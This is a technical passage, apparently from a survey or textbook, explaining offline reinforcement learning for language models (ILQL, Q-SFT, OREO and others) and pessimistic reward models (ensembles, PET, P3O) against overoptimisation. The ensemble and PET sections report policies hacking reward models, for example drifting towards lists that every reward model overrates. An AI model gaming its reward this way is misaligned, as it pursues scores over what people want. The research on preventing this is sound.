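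This is harder with text because a long prefix usually occurs only once, and the expectile of a single number is that number, whatever τ is. Any improvement over the behaviour in the data must therefore come from the network generalising across similar prefixes. If two conversations reach much the same point and one continues better, V there can be closer to the value of the better continuation. The network also has to average out luck by generalising in this way, since a good outcome may be due more to the other speaker than to the preceding words.

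### ILQL step by step

Training uses three copies of a pretrained language model.

1. Fine-tune one copy on the recorded text with ordinary next-token training. This is the behaviour model, an estimate of π_b.
2. Add three small networks, called heads, to another copy. Each of two Q heads outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary, and a V head outputs one value for the text so far.
3. Keep the last copy as a *target network*, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the value model at each update. Its slow movement keeps the value model from chasing its own latest errors.
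4. Fit V by expectile regression to the target network's Q-value for the recorded token, using the lower of the two heads' estimates to limit overestimation.
5. Fit the Q-value of the recorded token to r + γ · V(s′), where s′ is the text with that token added. If the token ends a turn, s′ also includes the other speaker's reply.
6. Add α times the CQL penalty, which for tokens is the ordinary cross-entropy loss applied to the Q-values.

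Training produces no separate policy. To write text, ILQL adds a multiple of the *advantage*, Q − V, to the behaviour model's log-probabilities and rescales the result to sum to 1:

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) · exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / β ).

ILQL's policy has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, with the advantage in place of the reward and the behaviour model in place of the reference model. ILQL therefore also has a behaviour constraint, with strength β. The multiplier 1/β can be adjusted after training, so one set of values gives a range of policies. Snell and colleagues also tried distilling the values into a new policy, the usual procedure in implicit Q-learning, and found that this was much more sensitive to its settings.

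### Why the values still need a conservative term

The CQL penalty matters because decoding uses the values of unrecorded tokens, even though the backups never do. The decoding formula takes a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary, but for each prefix only the recorded token had a target during training. The network's Q-values for all the other tokens are extrapolated.

A behaviour model also gives some probability to almost every token, however absurd. In the following example, the behaviour model gives probability to four tokens, and the value model's estimate for the least likely one is badly wrong. The multiplier is 1.

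| Token | Behaviour model | Advantage | Probability after reweighting | The same, with the mistaken advantage lowered to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common but weak | 60% | −0.5 | 8.5% | 28.4% |
| Good | 30% | 1 | 19.1% | 63.7% |
| Neutral | 9.9% | 0 | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| Junk | 0.1% | 8 (mistaken) | 70.0% | 0.1% |

The junk token's weight grows by a factor of e⁸, about 3,000, which outweighs its rarity. At a multiplier of 4, the lowest that Snell and colleagues tried on their dialogue task, the policy would choose it almost every time.

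The CQL penalty pushes each value down in proportion to its share of a softmax over all the values. Here the junk token's share is 99.9%, so nearly all of the push lowers the one estimate that causes the problem. Another remedy is to discard improbable tokens before the reweighting, which would remove the junk token. Snell and colleagues found that both remedies often work and chose the penalty because it needed less adjustment at decoding time.

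A heavy penalty can also do harm, because the penalty alone is smallest when the softmax of the Q-values reproduces the behaviour policy, and the values then contain no information about reward. Decoding with a multiplier of 1 would in that case square the behaviour model's probabilities and rescale them, giving the four tokens 78%, 20%, 2% and almost nothing. The resulting policy would be a sharper imitation of the data and would give the common but weak token a higher probability than the good one.

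Some published results fit this account. On a dialogue task with α = 1, ILQL did best when it always chose the token with the highest Q-value, without using the behaviour model. On the word game Wordle, with α = 0.0001, this rule got the lowest possible score at every setting, while combining it with the behaviour model worked well. This suggests that values learned with almost no penalty are usable only in combination with a behaviour model, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test of the penalty.

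### The yes/no test on Visual Dialogue

The dialogue task came from Visual Dialogue, a dataset of conversations about pictures. The model asks questions about a hidden picture and loses a point each turn until another model can identify the picture well enough from the answers. On this standard reward, the recorded conversations were already close to optimal, and offline reinforcement learning gained nothing. ILQL scored −5.21, while imitating the best conversations scored −5.07 and imitating all of them scored −5.25.

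To make the data a poor guide to scoring well, the researchers added a penalty of 2 points whenever the answer was exactly "yes" or "no". The questioners in the dataset ask many yes-or-no questions. The penalty depends on the other speaker's answer, so the model also has to anticipate that answer. The scores below are for each method's best setting, with the standard deviation across all the settings tried.

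| Method | Best score | Spread across settings |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| CHAI | −5.57 | 1.11 |
| One-step RL | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| Decision transformer | −6.70 | 1.15 |
| Per-token CQL | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −7.48 | 0.72 |
| KL-penalised Q-learning, after Jaques and colleagues | −10.05 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning on all the data | −10.85 | not applicable |

One-step RL is ILQL with τ = 0.5. It estimates how well the recorded speakers did after each token and favours the better tokens, without estimating how much better an improved speaker could do later. A decision transformer learns to imitate text labelled with its eventual reward, and is conditioned on a high reward at test time. Filtered fine-tuning imitates only the highest-scoring conversations.

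Per-token CQL differed from ILQL only in taking the maximum over all next tokens in its backups, and it scored 1.75 points worse at the same penalty weight of 1. So the conservative penalty did not make this maximum safe to use, and most of the benefit came from keeping tokens not recorded in the dataset out of the backups.

The spreads are harder to interpret. Snell and colleagues varied the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 for per-token CQL, but set it by hand to 1 for ILQL throughout this task. At a weight of 1, per-token CQL scored between −7.84 and −7.32, so its large spread comes mostly from a setting that they did not vary for ILQL. At a weight of 10, it scored about −11.8 whatever the multiplier, slightly worse than plain imitation, as one would expect if the penalty had far outweighed the reward.

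CHAI, a method by Verma and colleagues, applies CQL to whole utterances. It samples several replies from the behaviour model and sends the one with the highest Q-value. CHAI matched ILQL when well tuned. However, its penalty required alternative utterances for every turn in the data, which took more than 30 hours to generate on one GPU. At test time, CHAI took 12 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5 for ILQL.

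One-step RL got about 94% of ILQL's improvement over plain fine-tuning, which leaves little for repeated backups to add on this task. A Wordle dataset designed to show a case where they matter more mixed games from three programs. One played well but supplied only 9% of the games. Another opened with the same two guesses as the first, then repeated them until it lost. The third played moderately. One-step RL tends to undervalue the strong opening because most recorded games that begin with it end badly, while ILQL more often ranked the best guesses first. On guesses reconstructed from real games posted on Twitter, the difference was small, with ILQL losing 2.13 points per game and one-step RL losing 2.23.

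Strong optimisation also reduced variety. In a test on replying to Reddit comments without toxic language, ILQL with a multiplier of 32 wrote no toxic replies, but their entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was only 2 nats, compared with 151 at a multiplier of 4. Human raters marked none of 164 replies as toxic at a multiplier of 32, 4 of 164 at a multiplier of 4, and 12 of 158 from filtered fine-tuning. The lower multiplier thus gave most of the benefit while keeping the replies varied.

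All these models were versions of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. ILQL took about twice as long to train as supervised fine-tuning and needed two models at decoding time, so its results at this size are weak evidence of whether it would be worth using on a large model.

### Mixed results on other benchmarks

*LMRL Gym* (2023), a benchmark of eight text tasks, compared ILQL with Monte Carlo regression, a simpler way of learning values. At each token, Monte Carlo regression predicts the reward earned in the rest of the recorded episode. It uses no backups, so its targets never change during training. Scores run from 0 for the lowest possible return to 100 for the highest, with 50 for the dataset's average return.

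ILQL did clearly better than Monte Carlo regression in mazes and text-based navigation. In the version of the maze where the text gives the player's position, it scored 99.9 to 75.0. It also scored higher on Wordle (97.7 to 94.9). But Monte Carlo regression scored higher on chess endgames and on all three dialogue tasks: twenty questions (87.1 to 82.9), guessing a city (88.0 to 75.0) and selling a car (57.2 to 46.3). On car sales, ILQL also scored below the average of its data and below filtered imitation, which scored 54.8.

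*LMRL Gym* suggests that backups are harder to scale to complex language. Backups could also help more in some tasks than in others. In a maze, players who reach the same square by different routes read the same description, so a learner can combine the start of one route with the end of another. Conversations seldom return to the same point. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) make this argument for single replies in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*. Because each new token is added to the text before it, the possible replies form a tree whose branches never meet, so Q-learning has no advantage in principle over a decision transformer.

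Their experiments used customer-service and ticket-booking conversations and models of 82 and 355 million parameters. A reply earned a reward of 1 if its similarity in meaning to the human agent's reply, measured automatically, was high enough. ILQL was better at ranking replies than writing them, so they evaluated it only on ranking replies from an ordinary fine-tuned model. On one dataset, 28.5% of the replies it chose earned the reward, compared with 26.6% for a filtered fine-tuned model and 25.7% for a decision transformer. On another, ILQL and the decision transformer both reached about 44%.

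Sodhi and colleagues also changed the penalty to pull the policy towards the fine-tuned model's full distribution over next tokens instead of towards the one token in the data. This gives the value model information about every token for each prefix, which helps when prefixes do not repeat. Increasing the penalty's weight improved the results up to 0.05 and harmed them beyond that, as the penalty came to dominate the other losses.

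The two sets of results show that the more elaborate backups often did not improve on a simpler estimate of value. Neither set shows that value learning fails on language. Hong and colleagues cite both as evidence that supervised methods often beat Q-learning on natural language tasks, but in *LMRL Gym* ILQL lost to filtered imitation only on car sales.

Hong and colleagues offer two reasons for the poor scaling. First, a value head starts with random weights, so the fine-tuned model keeps the pretrained network's internal representation but discards its learned token probabilities. Second, the regression targets depend on the value model's changing estimates, and large networks fit moving targets badly. Their method, Q-SFT, is meant to remove both problems.

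### Q-SFT: values stored as probabilities

Q-SFT rescales rewards so that the total lies between 0 and 1. A value can then serve as a weight in the ordinary next-token loss. For a recorded token a with target w, training minimises

−w · log p(a|s) − [(1 − w)/(|A| − 1)] · Σ over a′ ≠ a of log p(a′|s),

where |A| is the size of the vocabulary. A token that leads to success has a target near 1 and gets almost the full imitation loss. A token that leads to failure has a target near 0, and most of its weight goes to the other tokens in equal parts.

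If the behaviour policy chooses a token 20% of the time and its target is 0.5, training moves p towards about 0.1. The output is thus roughly the product of value and frequency, w · π_b. Recovering the value requires dividing by π_b, which a separate fine-tuned model estimates. The target for the preceding token is therefore

w = r + γ · max over a′ of p(a′|s′) / π_b(a′|s′).

Training uses a classification loss, which tends to be more stable than regression. The probabilities come from the language model's existing output layer, so training starts from the model's learned estimates of which text is likely. The targets still change during training because they depend on a slowly updated copy of the model.

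Hong and colleagues state the following bound for the trained probabilities, where Q* is the Q-value under the best possible policy:

Q*(s, a) ≥ p(a|s) ≥ π_b(a|s) · Q*(s, a).

It applies to recorded states and to tokens with Q* of at least 1/(|A| − 1), and it assumes no sampling error. This threshold is negligible for a vocabulary of 50,000 but substantial for a game with a few dozen possible symbols. Tokens below the threshold can get probabilities higher than their Q*, because they receive part of the weight taken from other tokens.

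The bound makes the estimates conservative but still allows a wide range of values. If a token has a true value of 0.5 and the behaviour policy chooses it once in a thousand times, the estimate p can lie anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.5. A good token that is rare in the data may therefore get an estimate close to zero.

The upper half of the bound also allows inflated targets when one decision follows another, because the backup uses p/π_b and not p. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 under the behaviour policy and are each worth 0.5. The rarest gets half of the weight that the other two give up, so its p is about 0.25. This is within the bound, but p/π_b is about 25. The backup takes the maximum ratio, so the preceding token's target is about 25 instead of 0.5. Hong and colleagues' proof does not rule this out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the effect is large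 for tokens with a probability below about 1 in 50,000, and a typical prefix has many of them. An implementation has to cap the targets or leave very rare tokens out of the maximum.

Decoding is safer, because it uses p itself:

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) · exp( p(a|s) / β ).

Since p cannot exceed 1, a multiplier of 1 raises a token's odds by a factor of at most 2.7. The junk token in the earlier example would stay below 0.3% probability, however wrong its value was. Hong and colleagues used a multiplier of 1 for all their natural-language tasks, 4 for Wordle and 8 for chess.

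### Where Q-SFT wins and where it does not

Most of the language experiments used the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 medium. Q-SFT beat imitation most clearly at twenty questions, where it scored −13.1, compared with −17.3 for supervised fine-tuning and −14.2 for ILQL. GPT-3.5, a much larger model working from a prompt alone, scored −13.2. ILQL did slightly better at Wordle, scoring −2.08 against Q-SFT's −2.11, and Q-SFT had the highest score at chess. The Wordle and chess models started from random weights, so neither result tests the claim about pretraining.

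On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a described product, Q-SFT scored 0.63, prompted GPT-3.5 scored 0.60, and an offline variant of ArCHer scored 0.57. ArCHer is a hierarchical method that learns values for whole utterances and uses them to train a policy that writes token by token.

ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects. The experiments there used Q-SFT to fine-tune LLaVA-1.6, a model that takes both text and images. Q-SFT had the highest success rate on four of the six kinds of task. Prompted GPT-4V did better on the other two, with 45% against Q-SFT's 39% and 24% against 21%. ILQL did worse than supervised fine-tuning on four of the six. In a robotics test without pretrained weights, Q-SFT did better than Q-transformer, a specialised method, at picking up objects (94% against 92%) but worse at placing them (64% against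 68%).

Each figure comes from about 100 trials, so a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and several of these differences could be chance. Q-SFT's wide margins over ILQL on ALFWorld are more convincing. Hong and colleagues tested scaling most directly by training GPT-2 models up to about five times larger on a tenth of the twenty-questions data. Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew with model size, as expected if Q-SFT makes better use of pretraining. However, the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the result comes from a single task.

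### Newer methods mostly drop the conservative penalty

By 2024, interest had moved to mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the final answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, introduced OREO, which learns from recorded solutions, both correct and incorrect, and does not need them in pairs. It uses the relation between the optimal policy and its values that also underlies KLQ, with the Q-value written as r + V*(s′):

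β · log[ π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = r + V*(s′) − V*(s).

A token should become more likely exactly when it raises the value of the text. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and β = 1. The reference model is halfway through a solution and has a 50% chance of success. Its next token is equally likely to raise this chance to 90% or lower it to 10%. The penalised value is 0.62 now, 0.93 after the good token and 0.16 after the bad one. The best policy therefore multiplies the good token's probability by 1.37 and the bad one's by 0.63, which changes them from 50% each to 68% and 32%.

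OREO trains a policy and a value model together to reduce violations of this relation. DPO uses the same relation summed over a whole response, so it does not identify which step went wrong. OREO does not need to take a maximum over unrecorded tokens, but its guarantee of optimality assumes that the relation holds for every state and every token, and a dataset contains only a few of them. For the rest, OREO has no conservative value penalty but uses a behaviour constraint, an additional KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model.

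The method outperformed both DPO and imitation of correct solutions at several model sizes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, using only the original training problems. Using the value model to choose among partial solutions gave a relative improvement in accuracy of up to 17.9% over always taking the most likely token. When Wang and colleagues repeated the process on new solutions from the improved model, performance kept improving, while the gains from imitating correct solutions began to level off.

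VerifierQ (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2024) is closest to ILQL. It combines expectile regression with a version of the CQL penalty to train a verifier, a model that scores the steps of another model's solution. The verifier has to score unfamiliar steps whenever the other model makes an unusual mistake, so overestimates matter here too. The experiments used a verifier with 1.1 billion parameters.

Digi-Q (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to operate a phone from screenshots. It first fine-tunes a vision-language model to recognise whether an action changes the screen. It then freezes that model and learns Q-values with a small network on top, so that the moving targets cannot damage the large model. The policy learns to imitate the best of several sampled actions. Digi-Q uses Q-values only to choose among actions sampled from a policy trained on the data, much as BCQ does, and adds no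 explicit penalty on the values.

Q♯ (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids backups altogether. When the text grows deterministically and the reward comes at the end, the optimal penalised value has a closed form:

V*(s) = β · log E[ exp(R/β) ],

where R is the final reward when the reference model completes the text. A value model can learn the distribution of R from sampled completions, with no moving targets. Q♯ then uses these values to adjust the reference model's token probabilities, and a value model of about 1 billion parameters improved policies of up to 70 billion. It generates completions during training, so it does not work from a fixed dataset alone. A-star-PO, by Brantley and colleagues, divides the work differently. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), it estimates the optimal values offline and then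 trains the policy by simple regression on one fresh response per prompt.

### In-context value learning

The most recent of these methods starts from a different explanation of why token values are poor. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that a value model must infer from a half-finished solution both the right answer and how the policy is likely to continue. A single success or failure after thousands of tokens provides little information about either. Their value model therefore also takes as input other attempts at the same problem, each marked right or wrong. The policy never receives these attempts, so the method needs them only during training.

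The researchers generated 32 attempts per problem with Qwen3-1.7B and trained the value model to predict at each token whether the attempt would succeed. The value model uses the existing output layer and is trained to predict the recorded result, which avoids both faults that Hong and colleagues found in earlier methods. To check the predictions, the researchers restarted attempts from intermediate points and measured how often these succeeded. Giving the value model the other attempts as input reduced its error from 0.17 to 0.08 early in a solution, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle and from 0.05 to 0.02 near the end. Prediction loss followed a power law with an exponent of −0.16, so doubling the number of attempts lowers it by about 10%.

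The value model must not be given the result of the attempt it is scoring. Otherwise, it would output that result at every token, and no token would get more credit than another. In a test where the model was given the result, training loss fell to zero and the values became useless.

To test whether better value estimates improve a policy, Manvi and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with PPO on 1,024 attempts, using two ways of assigning credit. One relies almost entirely on the final result. The other credits each token only with the change in estimated value that it causes, so any error in the estimates directly affects the policy's training. The accuracies on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, were as follows.

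| Training method | Credit from the final result | Credit from token values |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with ordinary values | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| PPO with in-context values | 16.6% | 29.3% |

The untrained model scored 9.5%, DPO 14.5%, and GRPO 19.0%. GRPO is a widely used method that gives every token in a response the same credit. In-context values helped only when the policy relied on them, while relying on ordinary values did harm. The same pattern appeared on three other sets of problems.

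The method has no conservative term. It could do without one because the value model scored the 1,024 attempts once, before the policy changed, and the policy trained on those stored scores. The policy therefore could not search for text that the value model overrates. It could do so if it kept writing new solutions for the same value model to score. Manvi and colleagues list repeated training of this kind, larger models and rewards other than right or wrong as untested.

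The table shows which methods lower their value estimates and how large the models in the experiments were.

| Method | Conservative values? | What else limits the use of unsupported tokens | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | Yes, through a CQL term | Expectile backups and the behaviour model | GPT-2, 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters |
| CHAI | Yes, through CQL on whole utterances | Choice among sampled replies | GPT-2 small in the comparison by Snell and colleagues |
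| Q-SFT | Yes, because values shrink with frequency in the data | The behaviour model | GPT-2, 345 million to 1.5 billion; LLaVA-1.6 |
| VerifierQ | Yes, through an adapted CQL term | Expectile backups | 1.1 billion |
| OREO | No | KL penalty towards the reference model | Several sizes, including 1.5 billion |
| Digi-Q | No | Choice among sampled actions | About 7 billion for the value model |
| Q♯ | No | KL penalty towards the reference model | Value model of about 1 billion, policies up to 70 billion |
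| In-context value learning | No | Values computed once, on text already written | 1.7 billion |

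## How can a learned reward be made pessimistic?

The reward model in RLHF usually scores a response only once, after its last token (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Each token's value then depends on the final scores of the responses that could follow, so one overrated response inflates the value of every prefix that leads to it. Lowering that score corrects all these values at once. A CQL-style penalty on tokens would have to correct them one at a time, and it would also lower the values of rare tokens in responses that the reward model scores correctly.

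In PPO, fresh samples correct errors in the value network but not in the reward model. Hahami and colleagues treat the reward as the uncertain quantity in RLHF. Pessimism usually means replacing a response's score with a lower one that is still consistent with the preference data. The methods differ mainly in how they find that lower score.

### A lower confidence bound for linear rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2023) covers the case that is easiest to analyse mathematically, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). A frozen network supplies the features φ, so training only has to find the weights θ. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the preferences gives a best estimate θ̂.

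The reliability of θ̂ depends on which differences the annotators saw. Let d be the difference between the two responses' features in one comparison, and let S be the sum of d·dᵀ over all comparisons. With high probability, the true weights lie in the set where (θ − θ̂)ᵀ S (θ − θ̂) ≤ ρ², for a radius ρ that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. The lowest value that any weights in this set give to a policy π is

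L(π) = θ̂ · f(π) − ρ · √( f(π)ᵀ S⁻¹ f(π) ),

where f(π) is the policy's average feature vector minus that of a fixed baseline, such as the reference model. The baseline is needed because preferences determine only differences between scores.

Suppose the two responses differ by one unit of feature A in 100 comparisons and by one unit of feature B in a single comparison. The estimated weights are 1 for A and 1.5 for B, and ρ is 1. The lower bound is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for a policy that adds a unit of A and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for a policy that adds a unit of B. The pessimistic learner therefore chooses A, although B has the higher estimate.

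The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let J be the true value relative to the baseline and π̂ the policy with the highest lower bound. If the true weights are in the set, then for any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ J(π) − 2ρ · √( f(π)ᵀ S⁻¹ f(π) ).

The loss compared with π depends only on how well the data cover π. The data don't have to cover every bad policy the learner might try, because poor coverage lowers those policies' bounds. Collecting four times as many comparisons of the same kind halves the possible loss. Zhu and colleagues also showed that maximising the best-guess reward can fail on data where the pessimistic version succeeds.

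Very little of this applies to a large network, because reward-model training changes the features along with the weights, so there is no fixed φ. Treating all the parameters as weights would require a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries for a billion-parameter model, and a radius too large to be useful. Researchers can apply the bound to the last layer alone, where a few thousand features are manageable. The bound then measures uncertainty about how to weight the features, but not whether the features miss something, so a nonsensical response gets the same lower bound as a good one if their last-layer features are the same.

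### Ensembles and the formula behind them

An ensemble replaces the confidence set with several reward models. Researchers train them on the same preferences with different random seeds and treat disagreement between them as a sign of weak evidence. They commonly combine the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or, in the variance-penalised rule, the mean minus λ times the variance. Preferences do not fix the absolute level of a model's scores, so differences in level between models would count as disagreement. Subtracting each model's score for a reference response removes these differences.

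These rules began as heuristics. Hahami and colleagues derived all three from one problem. They imagine an adversary who replaces the believed distribution of rewards p with a less favourable distribution q, but pays for the change:

r̃ = minimum over q of { E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p) } = −β · log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

The result, r̃, is an *effective reward* that can replace the ordinary score in the RLHF objective. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and renormalise. As β grows, the penalty for changing the distribution dominates and r̃ approaches the mean, while as β approaches 0, r̃ approaches the lowest score. If p is a normal distribution with variance σ², r̃ is exactly the mean minus σ²/(2β), which is the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β).

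The following table applies the rules to two responses, each scored by three reward models.

| Rule | Scores 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | Scores 5, 3, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Effective reward, β = 10 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Effective reward, β = 1 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| Effective reward, β = 0.1 | 1.97 | −0.89 |
| Lowest score | 1.90 | −1.00 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.00 | −2.33 |

At β = 1, the adversary puts 98% of the weight on the score of −1, so the response with the higher mean gets a much lower value than the other. The last row shows a flaw in the variance-penalised rule, which gives the disputed response −2.33, lower than any of the three models' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the models' scores can produce such a value.

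They nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. When β is small, the exact formula depends heavily on a single low score, and a small ensemble has too few members to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. Their argument for this default is mathematical, so whether λ = 1/(2β) works well in training is an open question.

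Two assumptions matter more than the choice of rule. The first is that the same β applies to both the adversary and the KL penalty for leaving the reference model. Hahami and colleagues tie them only for simplicity, but doing so means that weakening the penalty also makes the reward more pessimistic. The second is that uncertainty should lower a response's score, which follows from the decision to guard against exploitation rather than from uncertainty itself. The standard Bayesian treatment of this objective averages over the uncertain reward and gives +β · log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the scores of disputed responses. At β = 1, the response with scores of 5, 3 and −1 would get 4.03.

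### What ensembles fixed and what they missed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules in the set-up of Gao and colleagues, which uses a gold reward model in place of human judgements. Their ensembles had five members, and in some runs a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With best-of-n sampling, the two pessimistic rules almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the final gold score by up to 70% over a single reward model. With PPO, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

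Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again varying the seed. Reward models that were about equally accurate on held-out preferences gave very different scores to a trained policy's responses, which is why combining them in an ensemble helps. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But even the more varied ensembles did not stop reward hacking, because all members shared some errors. For example, policies trained to be helpful drifted towards writing lists, and every reward model gave those responses high scores.

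No rule for combining scores can correct a mistake that all the models share. If a response is worthless and three models score it 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9, the effective reward at β = 1 is still 5.00. Disagreement between members measures how much the outcome of training varies, so it does not reveal a mistake that the training data or the pretrained network makes likely every time. Lightweight ensembles, which share one network and differ only in their final layers, save compute but presumably share more such mistakes.

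Later comparisons do not show that the pessimistic rules reliably beat the mean. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used ensembles as baselines for their own reward model, with GPT-4 as judge. Among the ensembles, the lowest-score rule had the best wins minus losses against their model on helpfulness prompts with Llama2-7B and, narrowly, with Llama3-8B. The plain mean did best with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the lowest-score rule can lose to the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are correlated, because the rule discards all but one score.

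### PET: training against the best of 64 responses

An ensemble contains only the reward models that training happens to produce. Another approach is to search for a reward model that fits the preferences about as well but rates the policy's most likely responses lower. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* introduced pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), which does this before the policy is trained.

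1. Train an ordinary reward model on the preference pairs.
2. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 responses from the SFT model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest. Draw one more response from the same model at a lower temperature, which makes its choices less random, to serve as the reference.
3. Change the reward model to reduce the following loss, then return to step 2 with new prompts:

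 score of the best of 64 − score of the reference response + c · preference loss.

4. After one pass through the data, train the policy on the new reward with PPO and no KL penalty.

The weight c, set to 10, keeps the model's scores consistent with the recorded preferences. If a response is overrated and the data contain no similar comparisons, the preference loss does little to keep its score high, so the score falls until another response ranks first. The score of a response that wins many recorded comparisons falls less easily, because lowering it raises the preference loss.

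This is close to CQL applied to whole responses. The best of 64 responses replaces the highest token values, the reference response replaces the recorded token, and the preference loss replaces the value-learning loss. Adversarial training is often unstable because it needs a policy that keeps up with a changing reward. PET avoids training such a policy because picking the best of 64 responses adapts immediately to each new version of the reward model.

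The tests used Pythia-1B for both the policy and the reward model. The task was summarising Reddit posts, and Qwen-2.5-32B judged the summaries against human-written ones. Each table cell gives the win rate, with the KL divergence from the reference model in brackets.

| Reward used in PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

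PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% with best-of-64 sampling instead of PPO, but the gain narrowed to 2.6 percentage points at 128 samples. Results with the ordinary reward were still improving at that point, so the gains are stronger evidence of better response ranking than of protection from overoptimisation.

In the PPO tests, PET without a KL penalty averaged 41.4% over two random seeds, barely ahead of the ordinary reward with a KL penalty, which averaged 40.5%. A direct comparison between the two policies favoured PET more clearly, with 57.2% of wins, but PET won only 51.2% against DPO. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3 in the first run and averaged 96.1 over two seeds, with an error of 2.2, compared with 95.0 for DPO.

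PET uses most of its compute to generate text. It generates 65 responses for every prompt it uses, whereas PPO typically generates one. The experiments still fitted on two A100 GPUs, and a finished reward model can be reused for several training runs.

### Does PET make the KL penalty unnecessary?

The conference version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, is subtitled "KL Regularization is Not Necessary". That is correct for these experiments, in which a policy 114 nats from the reference model wrote summaries as good as those of a policy 9 nats away. A large KL divergence is therefore not in itself a sign of reward hacking. The conference version also reports that PET removed most of the reward model's bias towards long responses, which would help explain why the policy could move so far without harm.

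This evidence is not enough to establish the general claim. PET lowers the scores of responses picked from 64 samples, and picking this way can move at most about 3.2 nats from the policy that wrote the samples. The PPO policy ended up 114 nats away, in a region that the adversarial training did not cover. The reward model generalised well enough there in these runs, but the procedure does not ensure that it will. The theorem behind PET does not cover this case either, since it compares only best-of-n policies. Its bound is also very loose. If scores range from −5 to 5, the bound for 100,000 comparisons exceeds the largest possible difference between two policies.

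The comparison with and without the KL penalty used only one weight, 0.05. That weight may have been too large for the PET reward, and a smaller one might have done better than none. PPO also ran for only one epoch, and longer training would be a harder test.

PET still uses the reference model, which supplies both the responses whose scores PET lowers and those whose scores it raises. PET thus moves part of the behaviour constraint into the reward. The evidence supports dropping the explicit penalty for a small model on two short-text tasks, provided that an independent judge checks the result.

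### P3O and PRPO: an adversary that keeps up with the policy

If the policy can leave the region where the adversary was trained, the adversary can be updated along with it. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy and its judge together throughout training. It also drops the assumption that every response has a score. Instead, it uses a *preference model* p(y₁, y₂), which gives the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ and can therefore represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The policy is trained to beat an opponent policy, and pessimism means assuming the least favourable preference model that fits the data.

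In this setting, the obvious form of pessimism fails badly. Pessimism about preferences can push a policy towards an unknown response, whereas pessimism about scores steers it away from such responses. Suppose the data show that y₁ always beats y₂ but contain no comparisons with y₃. If the opponent chooses y₃, then under the least favourable preference model it beats every other response. The only safe reply is to choose y₃ as well, since a response always ties with itself. Gupta and colleagues prove that the optimal pessimistic policy gives y₃ a probability of one half.

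Their remedy is to limit the opponent to responses that the data cover. The policy in the example then always chooses y₁. In general, if ε measures how much the plausible preference models disagree on the data and C measures how far a rival policy may depart from the data, the resulting policy beats any such rival with probability at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε).

With C = 4 and ε = 0.001, this guarantees a win rate of at least 37%. As in the linear case, the guarantee applies only to rivals that the data cover.

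The practical algorithm, P3O, starts from an ordinary preference model and repeats two updates. One trains the policy to win more often against a moving average of its past versions. The other changes the preference model so that the current policy wins less often, with a penalty for departing from the original on responses like those in the data. PRPO is the same algorithm with a Bradley-Terry reward in place of the general preference model. Both algorithms keep a KL penalty on the policy, but with β = 10⁻⁵ it has almost no effect.

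Gupta and colleagues ran experiments on summarisation, with a 770-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model, and on helpful dialogue, with 8-billion-parameter models. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared each policy's responses with the reference model's. The baselines were DPO, the simple policy-gradient method REINFORCE, and Nash-EMA, which also trains against a moving average but without pessimism. The researchers tuned each baseline's KL weight over a wide range.

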